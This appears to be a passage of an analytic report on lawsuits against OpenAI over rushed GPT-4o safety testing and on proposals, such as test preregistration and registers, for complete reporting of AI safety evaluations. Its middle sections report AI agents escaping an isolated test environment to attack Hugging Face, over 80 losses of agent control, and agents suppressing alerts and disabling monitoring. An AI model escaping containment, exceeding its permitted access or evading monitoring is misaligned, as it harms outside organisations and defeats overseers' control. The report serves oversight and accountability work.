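According to the Florida complaint, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's release. Florida alleges that OpenAI then gave GPT-4o one week of testing when it needed months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

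Florida's best evidence is that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks before release, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

That concession supports the charge that OpenAI rushed, but it is weaker evidence that the company deceived anyone. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its testing as adequate, but it quotes no OpenAI statement about how long the company tested GPT-4o. People can disagree in good faith about how much testing is adequate. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, OpenAI's statements could still be misleading even if it sincerely believed a week was enough, provided its own safety staff had advised otherwise. However, *Omnicare* was a securities case, and Florida is suing under a consumer law.

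The link between the short evaluation and the harms in the complaint is also uncertain. Florida points out that several people who killed themselves or others had used GPT-4o. But a team looking for catastrophic risks might not have tested how the model talks to a suicidal teenager, even with three months to do it. Florida has also sued for negligence, and the rushed schedule fits that claim better because a company can be negligent without saying anything misleading.

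### Testing single messages or long conversations

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but evaluated its safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". They say this "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed the danger.

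The choice of test can greatly affect how safe a model appears. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 single messages about self-harm, so it scores 99.9% on a test of single messages. If the rate stays the same throughout a conversation and the replies are independent, a person who sends 300 such messages has a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If the rate instead rises to one in 100 after the first 100 messages, the chance is 88%. The model still scores 99.9% on the test, because testing single messages doesn't measure how its behaviour changes during a long conversation.

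Replies within a conversation are not independent. Harmful replies may cluster in the same conversations, in which case fewer conversations would go wrong, but those that did would be worse. A developer can find out whether this happens only by testing whole conversations.

The Raine complaint gives an example of how judging each item separately might fail. According to the family, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages in Raine's conversations for self-harm, and ChatGPT had recorded that he was 16. Yet OpenAI's moderation software rated the risk of self-harm in the last photograph he uploaded at 0%. The software may have misread the photograph, but someone who knew what he had been writing for months would have had good reason to be alarmed.

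The evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-4o this way is indirect. The family claims only that the system card for GPT-5, a later model, "suggests" it. If OpenAI also tested long conversations and left out bad results, that would be the most serious kind of selective reporting. If it never ran such tests, it withheld no scores, though it may have had reason to expect worse scores in long conversations.

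Tests of single messages are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and they let a developer compare models on identical questions. Whether a good score misleads depends on how the developer describes it. In the example above, the developer could accurately say that the model responded safely to 99.9% of single messages, but saying that it "is safe for people in crisis" would be a claim about conversations the developer had not tested.

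Oregon relies on a test by Common Sense Media, an outside organisation that reviews technology for families. The organisation gave ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI offers to users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. According to Oregon's complaint, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other source of help in 25% of cases. This gives parents a result that OpenAI did not choose, but it can't be compared directly with a score for harmful replies, because offering no source of help is a different failure from giving harmful advice.

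### When OpenAI discovered and disclosed its agents' escapes

In California's case, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this the next day.

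OpenAI therefore took about a week to notice the attack and one day to tell the public. This is good evidence that nobody was watching closely enough, but not that OpenAI hid the attack. Bonta's office says OpenAI promised "constant oversight", but that is the office's paraphrase. If OpenAI did promise that, failing to notice the attack for a week would make the promise look false rather than merely incomplete. If it wrote only that it monitored its tests, the statement could be true but misleading, because readers would assume that the monitoring would catch an attack involving hundreds of agents.

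Other states had already complained about the test environment. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter in which several states wrote that the company had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure and isolated. The states were accusing OpenAI of unsafe conduct, but their accusation would also support a claim of deception if OpenAI had told people that the environment was isolated without checking.

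California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article does not mention when OpenAI discovered or disclosed this. If OpenAI already knew about it when it called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented" in July, it left out something that readers would have wanted to know, but it may not have found out until later.

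Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The delays could reflect slow detection, slow investigation or a decision to keep quiet. Only the last would be selective reporting, so judging a delay requires knowing when the escape happened, when the company discovered it and when the company disclosed it.

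### What the figure of 80 incidents means

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The outlet notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's phrase could mislead too, because readers might imagine 80 attacks on the scale of the one on Hugging Face.

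The figure would also be easier to interpret if people knew how many tests OpenAI had run. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would suggest weak controls, while 80 in a million would suggest that the controls nearly always worked. Even the lower rate could be unacceptable if a single failure can damage a hospital or a bank, and it would still contradict any claim that OpenAI always had its agents under control.

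California says it can't assess how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In a passage of the complaint quoted by The Vanguard USA, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages describing "select security incidents". The state is accusing OpenAI of selective reporting to a regulator, which will be easier to check than most of the other accusations because the court can compare the state's requests with what OpenAI supplied.

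OpenAI voluntarily published some of the evidence California is using against it. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both in the complaint, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state can fairly argue that these findings undermine OpenAI's earlier assurances, but using them this way may discourage other developers from publishing bad results.

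### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI rejects the accusation that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the Hugging Face attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. He also said OpenAI had notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports of their own.

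These reports count in OpenAI's favour because they gave outsiders a detailed account of an embarrassing failure. But they describe an attack that the victim had already made public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept silent about it. They are weaker evidence of how the company handles incidents that nobody else has noticed.

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. If OpenAI follows it, outsiders should hear about minor escapes as well as major ones. The framework does not resolve California's claim about what the company told the public before September. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise unless they know how many incidents there were.

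Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint has some truth to it, since Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Similar problems at other laboratories may help OpenAI show that it was not unusually careless, but they do not affect whether its statements about its own controls were accurate. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

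OpenAI has answered the suits about ChatGPT mainly by describing improvements. In its reply to Texas, it said it had worked with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards, and that safety standards should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Fox 7 Austin reported that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations, and that inappropriate responses became less common. These changes may protect users now, but the lawsuits are partly about what OpenAI told users before the changes.

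### Where the cases stand

By late November 2026, no court had announced a ruling on the merits of any of the state suits. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss several lawsuits brought by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Those cases are separate from Florida's own suit. Courts in California have combined many of the earlier private lawsuits against OpenAI into one proceeding.

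California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities being sued, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, the changes to testing and the loss of profits are probably a greater threat than the penalties.

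The FTC could end its investigation without bringing a case. If the state suits go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal records that would help establish how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o, whether it tested the model in long conversations, and when it learned of each escape.

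## Proposals for complete reporting of AI safety tests

California is using subpoenas and a lawsuit to get OpenAI's records of its safety tests. If developers had to routinely report every test, a regulator could find a failed run without going to court. The European Union and California already require large developers to report test results, but under either set of rules a developer might be able to leave out a failed run.

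### What developers must already report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets out what they must tell the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

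A developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report when it releases a model. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The developer must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it.

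On a natural reading, this rule bars a developer from omitting a valid run in which the model exceeded a danger limit. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and it might not count a run with a suspected software fault as a result. Pesticide companies used the word "relevant" to defend leaving toxicity studies out of European applications.

The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release and show it to the AI Office on request. An official who suspects that a run is missing can therefore look for it. But the developer does not have to announce runs beforehand, so the official has no list of planned runs to check the report against.

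The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples come only from tests the developer reports, so they cannot reveal a test it left out. They help an official understand what a test involved, but five are too few to check a score. If 4% of a model's answers are dangerous, five random answers have only an 18% chance of including a dangerous one. The official would need 74 answers for a 95% chance. The code allows the AI Office to ask for more than five samples.

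The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary only has to include "high-level descriptions" of the results. A developer could apparently give the AI Office the results of every run and publish only the best one without breaking this part of the code.

California's SB 53 requires less detail but makes it public. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires all developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model, but the basic report covers matters such as languages and intended uses, not test results. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add "summaries" of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card.

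A large developer could probably omit a failed run and still comply with this duty. It has to summarise only the assessments it conducts under its own safety framework, so it largely decides which tests count. If it blacks out information, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but these requirements don't apply to a run it never mentions. The main constraint on such omissions is the law's separate ban on misleading statements.

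SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to publish every run of certain tests, California could enforce that promise with the same penalties that apply to misleading statements, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor. Those penalties also give a cautious company a reason not to make the promise.

### Better forms for reporting results

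Researchers have proposed several standard forms for reporting tests, including the STREAM checklist. The "audit card" proposed by Staufer and colleagues would record the circumstances of a test as well as its results. Testers would describe their expertise, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

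A card of this kind can be complete even if the testing was poor. When the researchers graded existing reports, a report could get full marks for independent review if it disclosed that there had been none and justified this. The card's six main features do not include a list of every run.

*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, describes software that combines already public results with details about the models and tests, then flags what is missing, so developers don't have to fill in another form. The researchers applied it to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these details and the outsiders had supplied 16.6%.

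Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in settings may explain much of this, but readers with only one score can't tell how much another tester's would have differed. The software can't detect unpublished runs, and the researchers leave pre-test commitments to separate preregistration systems.

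*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a series by members of an international network of AI institutes, lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose: the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that could help attackers or spoil a test, not withholding bad results.

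An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still mislead readers, because the advice does not include listing every run. In the post's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. That interval does not account for the possibility that the evaluator ran the test five times and reported the result they liked best.

### Committing to a test before running it

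Preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores. The researchers found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. They preregistered their own study and disclosed where they departed from the plan. They also repeated their main analysis in 18 ways, changing which tests and models they included and how they treated answers their software could not read. A developer could do the same with a safety score to show whether a pass depends on which reasonable method it chose.

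*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before deciding whether to release a model, developers register the harms they will test for, how they will choose the prompts, the rate of harmful answers they want to be able to detect, and how the results will affect their decision.

The detectable rate shows how much a pass would prove. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer. Under the paper's proposal, independent evaluators would also judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim.

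A few proposals address where to record such plans. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, suggests something close to a trial registry but warns that it would need considerable support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites PREP-eval, a forthcoming protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registers of models, with details such as their size and the computing power used in training. A government could use such a register to see which models exist, but it would need a further rule to learn of every test.

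A plan does not prove what the developer ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that researchers usually control their own experiment logs, so they can choose which runs to share and change the logs before sharing them. Outsiders also need a way to check those logs before they can rely on a register.

### Outside reviewers and internal records

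The European code requires developers to have independent outsiders test their models in addition to their own testing. A developer is exempt if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that none were.

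Outsiders can run tests that a developer would rather avoid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of independent evaluators. But independent tests do not reveal the results of the developer's own tests.

Finding a discarded test run requires access to the developer's internal records. The research organisation METR reviews developers' risk reports, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

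Embedded evaluators could be well placed to notice and report a missing run, but only if they are allowed to search the test logs and publish what they find. The European code offers a partial precedent for the right to publish. It requires developers to give some outside evaluators access to a model after its release, and developers normally may not delay publishing the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A reviewer who sees only a finished risk report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but is little better placed than other readers to notice what the developer left out.

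### A register entry from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't reliably carry out a simulated cyberattack. Before testing the model, the developer files this entry with an outside registrar.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 41, without safeguards |
| Test | Version 3 of the simulated attack, with the scoring program attached |
| Settings | 200 attempts of two hours each, with a fixed set of tools |
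| Measure | Share of attempts in which the model takes over the target computer |
| Threshold | Above 10%, the developer must add protections before release |
| Invalid attempts | Only those with a documented technical fault, whether or not the model succeeded |

The developer can keep sensitive parts of a plan secret by filing a *hash*, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. The plans in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) have such hashes, but the recorded dates come from the author's own computer. An outside registrar would provide stronger evidence by recording when each hash arrived.

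When the test starts, software creates a log that the testing team can't edit. The log records the entry number, the version of the plan and every attempt. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a small-scale example in which a run began 18 seconds after the rules were final, and the run's log identified the version of the rules. Under the study's policy, any undisclosed departure from the rules voided the protection this gave.

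In the first run, the model succeeds in 31 of 200 attempts (15.5%), which is above the limit. Engineers then find that in 20 attempts, the target's password was in a file the model could read. They record the fault, fix it, file an amendment and repeat all 200 attempts with the same checkpoint. This time the model succeeds 17 times (8.5%).

Without a register, the developer could publish only the 8.5% result and truthfully say it is below the limit. A register requires the developer to include both runs in the card and explain the fault. A reviewer can then check in the log whether the fault accounts for the first result. The table shows two possibilities.

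| Successful attempts | The fault explains the first result | The fault does not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 20 faulty attempts | 20 | 3 |
| First run, 180 valid attempts | 11 (6.1%) | 28 (15.6%) |
| Second run, 200 attempts | 17 (8.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| All 380 valid attempts | 28 (7.4%) | 45 (11.8%) |

The developer could publish the same 8.5% whether the success rate across all valid attempts is below or above the limit. If the model succeeded in all 20 faulty attempts, the developer was right to distrust the first result, and the rate across valid attempts is below the limit. If it succeeded in only three, the fault hardly mattered, and that rate is above the limit.

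Reruns also cause bias if engineers look for faults only after bad results. Suppose a model passes a test by succeeding in 10% or less of 200 attempts, and its true success rate is 12%. It has about a 23% chance of passing in one run. If the developer finds a reason to repeat every failed run, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40% with one rerun and 72% with up to four.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI research agents in which the auditor decides beforehand how much total risk of a false result to accept. Every registered audit that starts uses up part of that allowance, even if it never finishes. A similar rule for safety tests would help, because a developer that wanted the option of a rerun would have to meet a stricter standard on each run.

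The European code already requires developers to give testers enough engineering support to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. This is a cautious way to test for dangerous abilities, because testers check reassuringly low scores for faults as well as alarmingly high ones.

A rerun is easier to trust if nobody knew the original result when they ordered it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, two test episodes had to be restarted because the computer had gone to sleep during them. A comparison of two clocks revealed the interruptions, and according to the paper, nobody read any results until the last episode had finished. Engineers who search for a fault because a model has failed already know the result, so they need to publish both runs.

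Finally, the system card must account for every entry in the register, including tests that the developer abandoned. Otherwise, the developer could file ten entries with different thresholds and reveal only the one whose threshold the model met.

### Objections to a register

Developers run thousands of quick tests while building a model, and few would have time to write a plan for each. A workable rule could cover only tests that a developer uses to decide whether to release a model or cites as evidence of safety. Other tests would count as exploratory, and the developer could not use them to reassure readers.

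This exception would let a developer run several exploratory tests and register only the one it expected the model to pass, just as a chemical company could run an unannounced pilot study. Outsiders could reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests. An alarming exploratory result might also be left off the card, unless the rules required a registered test whenever an exploratory one exceeded a danger limit.

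Models also change quickly, sometimes from week to week, but a new version does not always need a new plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that researchers registered on March 25, 2026, with rules for which future models it would cover, and then applied to six models released later. A developer could similarly file one plan for a family of models and have software add an entry for each checkpoint the developer tests. Some plans will still become outdated, for example when a test is too easy for newer models. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training.

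A vague plan is of little use, because a developer that promises to "assess cyber capabilities using appropriate methods" can choose almost any measure later. Medical journal editors have complained of vague entries in drug-trial registries. A registrar could reject any entry without a numerical threshold and require the scoring program as well as a description of it. These requirements are easier to meet for AI tests than for most drug trials, because software can score many AI tests automatically. But a precise plan can still be bad if the developer sets a threshold that no model is likely to reach, so an independent expert would have to judge the threshold.

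Publishing detailed plans for testing dangerous abilities could help someone misuse those abilities. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies and developers. A public entry might read "biological test 3, completed", while a regulator holds the full plan and result.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that registering an experiment and then publishing nothing may reveal sensitive information. Readers might guess, for instance, that a dangerous method worked. A register would reveal less if it withheld the results of all tests in a sensitive category, whether good or bad. The post also considers whether gaps in the database could point novices towards dangerous research, but suggests that the same objection would apply to any clear overview of a field.

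A duty to disclose might also lead developers to test less. A developer that never runs a test has no failure to register, and California has already cited OpenAI's own published findings against the company. Regulators can partly solve this by making some tests compulsory. The European code requires developers to evaluate their models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 lists no required tests, so a developer there could respond to a stricter disclosure rule by promising fewer tests in its framework.

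Regulators could also reduce the risks developers face when they report honestly. Under the European Commission code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same principle could apply to failed runs in a register. Optional tests that might reveal an unexpected danger are harder to protect. The code requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the developer still largely decides how thorough it is.
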